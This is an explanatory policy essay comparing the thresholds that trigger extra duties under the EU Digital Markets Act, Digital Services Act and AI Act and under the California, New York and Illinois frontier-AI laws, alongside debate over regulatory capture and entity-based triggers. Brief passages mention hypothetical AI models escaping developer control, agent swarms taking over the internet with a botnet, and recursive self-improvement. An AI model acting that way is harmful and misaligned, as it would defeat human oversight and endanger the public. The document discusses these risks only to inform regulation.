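# Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act thresholds as models for tiering AI rules

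## The thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and AI law

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) are European Union regulations, adopted in 2022, that impose extra legal duties on very large digital companies and services. The DMA is a competition measure that restricts how the owners of major platforms may treat the businesses and consumers who depend on them. The DSA deals with illegal content and wider social harm online. Under both laws, numbers such as turnover, market value or monthly users largely determine who carries the extra duties. Lawmakers writing rules for advanced AI also have to separate a few large actors from everyone else, but they have mostly chosen a different measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

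A *tier* is a class of companies, services or models that carries extra duties. The *trigger* is the measured fact, such as revenue, users or training computation, that places something in the tier. *Designation* is a regulator's formal decision to put a particular company, service or model in the tier. Tiers let legislators demand a lot from a few organisations without imposing the same costs on everyone else.

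Different thresholds pick out different organisations. Turnover and user numbers indicate a company's size in the market, while training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. A small laboratory may train a more capable model than one offered by a company with hundreds of millions of customers. Anyone using EU platform law as a pattern for tying AI safety duties to concentrated power needs to know what its thresholds measure and which duties depend on them.

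### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) applies only to companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as gatekeepers. Some digital services have become the main route by which businesses reach their customers, so their owners can set the terms for using them. To be designated, a company must provide at least one "core platform service". Article 2 lists ten kinds: online intermediation services (which include app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. AI models are not listed separately. A business user is a person or company that uses one of these services commercially to offer goods or services to others, and all other users are end users.

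Article 3 sets three conditions, and a gatekeeper must meet all of them. Each condition has a number attached, and a company that reaches the number is presumed to meet the condition:

- The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market. The number is EUR 7.5 billion or more in yearly EU turnover for the three most recent financial years, or a market value that averaged EUR 75 billion or more over the latest one. The company must also provide the same core platform service in at least three member states.
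- Its core platform service is an important gateway for business users to reach end users. The number is 45 million or more end users active in the EU each month, together with 10,000 or more business users active there over the year, both measured in the last financial year.
- It has an entrenched and durable position, or will foreseeably have one soon. The presumption arises when the service has reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

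Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper unless it proves otherwise. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after investigating factors such as network effects, data advantages and how hard it is for users to switch.

The DMA's financial test applies to the whole corporate group, because the act's definition of an undertaking includes every enterprise under common control, while the user test applies to a single service. Either turnover or market value can satisfy the financial test, so a company that earns little in Europe can still meet it through its valuation. The figures came out of political negotiation. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, described them as roughly the top half of a stock index of 50 companies, according to Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability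 at heart of provisional agreement*.

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it, and its decision lists each service that counts as a gateway. The company has six months from that listing to comply. If nobody contests anything, full compliance comes about ten months at most after the company meets the thresholds. The Commission must review each gatekeeper's status at least every three years and look for new candidates every year.

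The duties, in Articles 5 to 7, apply to the listed services. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a listed service with data from its other services unless the user consents. It may not stop businesses from offering better prices elsewhere, and it must let them tell customers about those offers free of charge. It must also allow other payment systems inside apps and open its messaging service to rivals, according to EUbusiness's copy of a Commission briefing. These rules concern fair dealing and open markets. None requires a gatekeeper to find out whether its product is dangerous, so a drafter who borrowed the DMA's trigger for an AI safety law would have to take the duties from elsewhere.

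### Very large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers far more companies than the DMA because it applies to online intermediaries of every size. It adds duties in layers. All intermediaries must provide a contact point and clear terms of use. Hosting services must also let people report illegal content and give reasons when they remove something. Online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, must also have a complaints system and label advertisements, though small companies are exempt from most of the duties in this layer.

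The heaviest obligations in the Digital Services Act apply to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Article 33 sets a single threshold for both, 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, or about a tenth of the EU's population. Under the article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission must adjust the figure whenever the population grows or shrinks by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level.

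The Commission makes the designation after consulting the member state where the provider is based, and relies mainly on figures that the services supply. According to the European Commission's *DSA* page on very large platforms, every platform and search engine, whatever its size, had to publish its user numbers by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months. The regulator therefore gets regular data on services below the threshold as well as above it. Counting "recipients" is harder than it might seem from a single threshold number.

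A designated service has four months from notification to comply. Its provider must then assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks the service creates. In the DSA, systemic risk means harm to society from a service of very wide reach. The law lists the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health and the wellbeing of minors. The provider must reduce the risks it finds, pay for a yearly independent audit, keep a public archive of advertisements, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one way of ranking content without profiling the user. The Commission becomes the main supervisor of these services, while national authorities supervise smaller platforms.

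These duties are much closer to AI safety law than the DMA's are because they include risk assessment, mitigation and outside audit. The trigger is also simpler, since the 45 million figure is the entire test under Article 33 of the DSA but only one part of the DMA's case about a company's economic position. Article 33 does not test turnover or market value, so Wikipedia is a VLOP even though a charity runs it. The article also has no separate route for a smaller service that seems unusually harmful.

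### General-purpose AI models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. All providers of these models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A higher tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

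"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in the AI Act than in the DSA, centred on a model's capabilities but also taking in its reach. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of that part of the Act, covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risks must have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model.

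The main trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, or ten trillion trillion operations. That figure remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. Whether it should change is still debated, and Article 51 gives the Commission power to amend it.

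The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it, so the deadline can fall before training ends. In *Recital 112*, a part of the AI Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators reason that training a model takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing resources in advance. A provider may argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The wording of this exception in the European Commission's *Article 52* closely follows the DMA. Both laws call for "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," the usual result should not follow.

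The AI Act also uses a numerical threshold, but the Commission can decide to place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The technical criteria are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used for training, which the Commission may also estimate from cost, time or energy. The Commission must also consider the kinds of input and output the model handles and its benchmark results. The last two criteria concern the model's reach. The first is its impact on the internal market, which the Commission must presume to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The second is the number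 of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

The AI Act uses the same figure of 10,000 business users as the DMA, but gives it a much weaker effect. Reaching it meets one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still conclude that the model belongs in the tier. A provider with 10,000 business customers and a model below the compute threshold has no duty to notify on that ground alone. Recital 111, in the copy by Mishcon de Reya, allows thresholds to take into account how a provider will market the model or how many users it may affect. A user-based trigger would therefore fit the Act's reasoning, although the legislators did not write one into Article 51.

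Once a model is in the tier, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Article 52 allows no transition period like the DMA's six months or the DSA's four. The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office and must publish a list of the models in the tier.

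### Two numbers in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general models, and all three combine a measure of the model with a measure of the company. The California legislature wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its law defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded USD 500 million in the preceding calendar year.

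New York and Illinois use the same two numbers. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before that act took effect. Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as bill SB 315 and which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than USD 1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping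 control.

The two thresholds create two tiers. A developer that crosses only the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold as well must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from its internal use of its models.

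Revenue also determines who can be fined, because the civil penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers. The maximum penalty in California is USD 1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is USD 1 million for a first violation and USD 3 million for later ones. A developer with a very powerful model and USD 400 million in revenue must still report a dangerous incident, but the attorney general cannot seek one of these penalties if the developer fails to report it.

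The states differ more in procedure than in scope. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three shorten the period to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement naming their main owners. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from USD 100 million to USD 500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

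New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer by its computing, but the 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from USD 10 million and USD 30 million to their present level.

Unlike the DMA's turnover test, the revenue test in these state laws serves to exempt small developers from a tier defined by compute. California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue here is a proxy for the ability to bear the cost of compliance. Revenue from any business counts, including an affiliate's sales of products unrelated to AI, and no clause refers to customers, market share or dependence. The threshold is also about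 one-fifteenth of the DMA's turnover figure, before currency conversion, and the DMA counts only turnover within the EU.

### The tests side by side

| Law | Trigger for the tier | Who decides | Main extra duties | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | EUR 7.5 billion EU turnover (three years) or EUR 75 billion market value; 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users (three years) | Commission, by designation | Limits on combining data; fair terms for business users; interoperability | 6 months after the listing of the service |
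| DSA | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Commission, by designation | Yearly risk assessment; mitigation; independent audit; data access for researchers | 4 months after notification |
| AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training, or equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | Automatic on high-impact capabilities; Commission decision under Annex XIII | Model evaluation; risk mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | 2 weeks to notify; no transition period in Article 52 |
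| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and more than USD 500 million revenue | The developer, by applying the definition | Safety framework; risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026; no grace period for newcomers |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | The developer, which must file a disclosure statement | As California, with incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
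| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The developer, which must file a disclosure statement | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Disclosure from 2027; framework and audits from 2028; newcomers have 90 days before the audit duty begins |

The column on who decides shows a practical difference. Under the DMA and the DSA, a company takes on the extra duties only after the Commission issues a decision naming it. Everyone then knows which companies are in the tier, and a company that disagrees can challenge that decision in court. This process causes delay, but the delay is usually tolerable in platform markets because a service takes years to gather 45 million users.

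The state laws and the compute route in the AI Act apply automatically. A developer has to apply the definition to itself, and the authorities may learn that it got the answer wrong only after it has released a model. Automatic entry suits a field in which a developer can plan a training run and release the result within months, but it requires a trigger that the developer can calculate in advance without much argument. Training compute and last year's revenue come close to this. An AI law that instead adopted concepts such as an "important gateway" or an "entrenched and durable position" would probably also need case-by-case decisions like the Commission's.

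## Deciding what an AI tier is meant to catch

Governments agree more on what AI developers should have to do than on which developers should have to do it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US and European AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that governance approaches converge but differ in which companies along the supply chain have duties and in how large a model must be to be covered. A drafter cannot settle a tier's scope without first deciding which harm it is meant to prevent. The laws described so far target three different harms: market power, reach across society and dangerous capability.

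### Three harms and how they arise

The DMA targets market power, such as a booking website's hold over the hotels that depend on it. The harm grows with the number of dependent businesses and with how hard it is for them to leave, and it usually builds up over years. Turnover, market value and several years of high user numbers are reasonable evidence of market power.

The DSA targets reach. Recommending one harmful video to one teenager may do limited damage, but a system that makes similar recommendations to 45 million people can affect public health or an election, even if every user could easily switch to a rival. The number of people therefore matters much more than the owner's profits.

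The AI Act's upper tier and the US state laws mainly target dangerous capability, and the number of users is a much less useful measure of that. One person who gets expert help with a pathogen could cause a catastrophe. A model that escapes its developer's control, or that a foreign intelligence service steals, could cause one before it has any customers. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, lists four such risks in its *Advanced AI Framework*: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The company chose them because they could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term.

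In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of cooperating AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The developer's market share would have little effect on whether that happened.

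A trigger that suits one of these harms can therefore miss the others. Wikipedia has enormous reach, but no business depends on it to sell anything. A cloud provider may have thousands of corporate customers who cannot easily leave, but hardly any direct contact with the public. A laboratory with a powerful unreleased model may have no users or dependent businesses. Wikipedia would meet the DSA's user threshold and the cloud provider might meet the DMA's tests, but the laboratory would not meet either law's numerical thresholds.

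The harms overlap. If thousands of companies build products on the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of their customers, which is why the AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach and the spread of harm through other products. Reach makes a dangerous model worse, but a model can be dangerous without it, so a drafter who treats reach as a precondition will overlook dangerous models that few people use.

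Capability can also create power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei worries that rapid AI progress could allow a range of dangerous actors to seize power by surprise. That kind of power might appear before the developer had large sales. The DMA presumes an entrenched position based on three years of user numbers, so that test would detect such power late or never.

### The argument that safety rules protect the leaders

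Antitrust critics of the AI industry think that safety law has started from the wrong harm. In their 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power*, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that the largest companies dominate AI because of their advantages in data, computing power and geopolitics. They wanted companies to bear the burden of showing that they do no harm. *AI in the Public Interest*, published the same year by Barry Lynn, Max von Thun and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, treated monopoly as the central threat and competition policy as much of the remedy. On this view, a safety law that doesn't change the structure of the market may strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain.

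This could happen in several ways, the simplest of which is cost. A team that tests for biological risk, a security programme and an outside evaluator take up a far larger share of income at a company with USD 50 million in sales than at one with USD 50 billion. The leading laboratories also know most about testing frontier models, so legislators are likely to turn those laboratories' existing practice into the legal standard, which newcomers then have to copy.

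Coordination is a more serious worry for competition lawyers. Constantin also reported that in September Amodei asked the US government either to mediate safety talks between competing laboratories or to permit them through a narrow antitrust waiver. The purpose may be sincere, but an agreement among rivals about how quickly to improve their products looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, which competition law normally forbids because it harms customers and protects the participants' positions.

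Critics can also draw on Anthropic's own account of its strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. He concedes that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary that supports strong regulation, replies that this is a poor bargain if even the best practices are inadequate. An antitrust critic would raise the more basic objection that a company that believes its own leadership makes the world safer will find it hard to tell a rule that protects the public from one that protects its lead.

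Some people who share that suspicion still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants the government to act and thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no rules are needed, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the solution. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

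The entrenchment argument, that large companies gain from burdens on small ones, supports exempting small companies from safety duties, but it gives much less support to using market power as the trigger for those duties. A statute based on the principle that duties should follow power could do either. With an exemption, dangerous capability triggers the duties and small companies are excused, which is roughly what California, New York and Illinois have done with their revenue threshold. With market power as the trigger, a powerful company has the duties whether or not it has a dangerous model. A safety duty imposed on a powerful company with harmless products does nothing for its smaller rivals and prevents no catastrophe.

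Antitrust critics have a separate reason for targeting power. A regulator may find it politically impossible to withdraw a model on which hospitals, banks and ministries depend, so the model's developer needs closer supervision before things go wrong. This is a good argument for stricter duties on dangerous developers that are also powerful, but it does not justify exempting dangerous developers that lack power.

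### Small developers and the compute line

A developer with little revenue can still train a dangerous model. Investors may fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything, and some laboratories do not want to sell anything soon. Low revenue may even be a warning sign, since a company short of money has a reason to cut back on security and testing.

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the entrenchment argument exaggerates the burden on small companies, because a high compute line already leaves almost all of them out. How far this is true depends on where the line is. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at best, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10^25 operations take

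10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or roughly 7 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for USD 2 an hour, the computation costs about USD 14 million. The same calculation gives USD 140 million for the 10^26 operations in the state laws. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a great deal to both figures, and newer chips would reduce them.

Most small companies cannot train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but a well-funded start-up could train one with 10^25. A low compute threshold covers more of the small developers that might be dangerous, but it also strengthens critics' argument that regulation entrenches large companies.

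The right compute threshold also changes over time. LawAI, a legal research group, warned a California working group on frontier models that a threshold can come to cover too little, too much, or both. A dangerous model can fall below the threshold because of more efficient training, distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), or extra computation when the model answers. Meanwhile, some models above the threshold become so ordinary and well understood that they no longer deserve special attention. A compute threshold protects small companies only while dangerous models remain expensive to train.

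Adding a test of company size protects small companies more reliably, but it widens the gap in coverage. A developer could spend USD 140 million on a training run at California's threshold and still stay out of the state's upper tier because it has no revenue.

### The exchange between Amodei and Sacks

The argument about who benefits from AI safety law flared up again at the end of November 2026. Amodei published his second essay on pacing on 30 November, weeks before the Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He offered an early outline of a law with five elements:

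- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without much human involvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to help develop the next one, and David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", called the plan regulatory capture. The article summarises a column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, which took the companies' appeals as an admission that they do not trust themselves to control what they are building.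 Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column and also raised the possibility that the companies want rules that cement their position and block new competitors.

Anthropic had already proposed numerical thresholds for a tier in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would apply to a developer whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP to train and which either earns more than USD 500 million a year from AI or spends more than USD 1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The state laws have no equivalent to the spending condition, which would cover a laboratory with huge investment and no sales. In July 2025, Anthropic had suggested thresholds of USD 100 million in annual revenue or USD 1 billion in spending, according to PPC Land's *anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier ai models*.

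Market share and customer dependence are not part of this trigger. Once a developer is in the tier, Anthropic wants the regulator to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard. Company size would matter again only for fines, which would rise with global revenue.

This trigger is in some tension with the comparison Amodei used to justify regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration and calls for mandatory testing of models "above a threshold of compute". The proposal does not mention revenue. Aviation regulators do not let a manufacturer skip certification of an airliner because its sales are low. If a frontier model is like an aircraft, the exemption for small developers needs another justification, such as the entrenchment argument or evaluators' limited capacity.

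Sacks had objected to the compute figure before he objected to the essay. In October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Sacks replied with a post, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), asking whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", although some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

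If the framework's financial conditions apply, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because a start-up would have to train a very large model and also pass USD 500 million in AI revenue or USD 1 billion in research spending. Sacks's "eventually" is easier to defend, because the revenue figure would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI market. Amodei has remarked that teams of only a few people already run businesses with hundreds of millions in revenue. Anthropic responds that a government agency should review the criteria at least once a year.

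Whether Amodei's waiting period would entrench the leaders also depends on the trigger. Suppose a leading laboratory has to wait 90 days before using its new model to build the next, while a competitor six months behind is outside the tier and gains ground by continuing. If both are in the tier, the gap between them stays about the same. The rule therefore handicaps the leaders if the tier is narrow and comes closer to the entrenchment Sacks fears if it is wide.

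Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability has the advantage of needing no tier, since anyone who causes harm can face a claim. Amodei wants to keep it alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz quotes him saying that compliance with AI legislation should not shield a company from claims. Amodei's position is the stronger one for catastrophic harm. Small developers, which a revenue test leaves out, could never pay for USD 1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them much less reason to be careful than it gives a rich company.

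Safety advocates also accused Anthropic of serving its own interests, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the October draft read like a victory of business interests over safety. He compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could get a model blocked only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the laboratories. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted evaluators would compete to offer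 the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In his November essay, Amodei then argued that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

Sacks objects to which companies would be in the tier, while Hashim objects to what those companies would have to do. A drafter could satisfy both by imposing demanding duties on a narrow tier. Borrowing the DMA's gatekeeper test would keep start-ups out, as Sacks wants, but would not address lenient evaluators.

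### Four kinds of developer

Power and danger can occur together or separately, which gives four cases. The table assumes that the tier is meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. It simplifies the legal tests, and individual companies need closer analysis.

| Developer | Market power or user count | Compute alone | Compute plus company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and dangerous: Alphabet, a DMA gatekeeper that trains frontier models | Caught | Caught | Caught |
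| Powerful but not dangerous: Booking, a DMA gatekeeper that sells travel | Burdened without a safety reason | Left out | Left out |
| Weak but dangerous: a laboratory with a frontier model and no product | Missed | Caught if training passes the line | Missed unless its spending is high enough to count |
| Neither: a small company with a modest translation model | Left out | Left out | Left out |

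Alphabet is easy to classify because every trigger gives the same result. Arguments for competition-style tests often rely on companies like Alphabet, which make market power look like a better guide to danger than it is.

Booking's hold over hotels is a good reason to impose DMA duties on it. But requiring the company to test for biological weapons risk would waste its money and, worse, the time of the few people qualified to check the results. An AI tier based on user count would impose the same wasteful testing on Wikipedia. Any compute threshold would exempt both organizations unless they trained a very large model.

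Suppose the laboratory without a product has no revenue, spends USD 600 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that such a model belongs in the upper tier. California would place the laboratory in the lower of its two tiers. Anthropic's June proposal would not cover the laboratory because it spends less than USD 1 billion. The numerical thresholds in the DMA and DSA would not cover it either.

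A compute threshold easily excludes the translation company. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold. Misclassification happens nearer the frontier, where the threshold can impose obligations on a large model that has proved harmless or miss a small one that has proved dangerous.

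These errors are not equally harmful. If the Commission overlooks a gatekeeper, businesses pay too much or lose sales until it corrects the mistake, which it can usually do within a year or two, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. A safety tier should therefore accept more unnecessary entries than a competition tier, particularly where the extra duty is only to notify a regulator or publish a short report. The case for sparing small companies is stronger for heavier duties, such as a yearly audit or a 90-day wait.

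## Choosing what to designate: a company, a service or a model

The four cases above all classify the developer, but the laws use different units. A company may run dozens of services, a service may use several models, and one model may be built into thousands of other companies' products. A drafter has to decide which of these to measure and which the duties will cover, and the two can differ.

| Law | What the trigger measures | What enters the tier | What the extra duties cover |
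|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | The corporate group's finances and one service's users | A company, for each service on its list | Mainly the listed services |
| DSA | One service's users | The service | That service and its related systems |
| AI Act | One model's training compute, or its capabilities and reach | The model | The provider's work on that model |
| California, New York and Illinois | One model's training compute and the corporate group's revenue | The developer | The developer's frontier models, including internal use |

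The DMA designates companies, but much of what a gatekeeper does stays outside it. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers for a total of 23 services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). It left out Gmail and Outlook.com, which Alphabet and Microsoft own, because it accepted that these email services run on open standards and are not an important gateway to customers. A gatekeeper's new chatbot also starts out undesignated. The consent rule for combining personal data can still apply to it, and the Commission has been discussing with gatekeepers what that rule means for training AI models.

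Under the DSA, the unit of designation can be smaller than an app. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because its Channels feature had 51.7 million monthly users. The AI Act classifies individual models, so a provider can have one model in the upper tier and another outside it.

### The argument for entity-based triggers

An *entity-based* trigger looks at the developer as a whole rather than at any single model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes one for the most advanced AI. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its main example of a model-based trigger is SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept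 the use of proxies, which are common in law, but they think training compute is a bad one.

Their argument starts with what the count leaves out. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks the longer it runs. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. LawAI had warned that the bill would leave a gap in coverage for models like this.

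Training computation is also hard to define. Legislators have to decide whether it includes the computation used to produce synthetic training data, and whether a failed run counts twice if engineers restart it from an earlier checkpoint. A model that keeps learning after release is a worse problem because its training never ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan think each of these questions has several defensible answers, so different states may choose different ones and companies may arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

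A law could avoid the proxy by using dangerous properties themselves as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise against this for now, because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to test for them. Such a trigger would also reward developers for not testing for those properties.

Some risks are not tied to any one model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so carelessly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them would count as a frontier model alone.

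Ball and Ramakrishnan draw their alternative from financial regulation because they think a frontier laboratory is more like a bank than a drug maker. US regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because a medicine seldom becomes riskier through anything its maker does after shipping it. At a bank, a failure elsewhere in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight, so many of a bank's duties depend on what kind of institution it is and how large.

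Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than USD 1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only illustrative, and they mention counting only spending on computing as another option. They expect legislators to revise such a figure less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A high figure also exempts start-ups and lets the regulator focus its scarce expertise on frontier developers.

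Company-wide duties also avoid the need to decide when a model is new enough to require a fresh disclosure, which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing models. A regulator that supervises the company can instead ask it to report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying.

This is the most persuasive part of the proposal, but it does not require a spending trigger. A law can use a model to decide which organisations are in the tier and then impose duties on the whole organisation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step. California, New York and Illinois do roughly this. A spending trigger also would not tie safety duties to market power, because research spending reflects how hard a company is trying to build advanced AI and is a poor guide to how many businesses depend on the result.

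### Conglomerates, spin-offs and cheap laboratories

It is hard to decide which of a conglomerate's activities should count towards a threshold. A company such as Amazon builds data centres that serve both its cloud customers and its own researchers. The sample clause counts only work intended to develop advanced general models, which is a closer fit than counting every affiliate's revenue, as the state laws do. The cost of a shared data centre still has to be divided up, and a company near the threshold will prefer the division that keeps it below. The rules also need to limit which parts of the company the duties cover. Otherwise, a retail or delivery business would have to follow AI security rules because it shares a parent with a laboratory.

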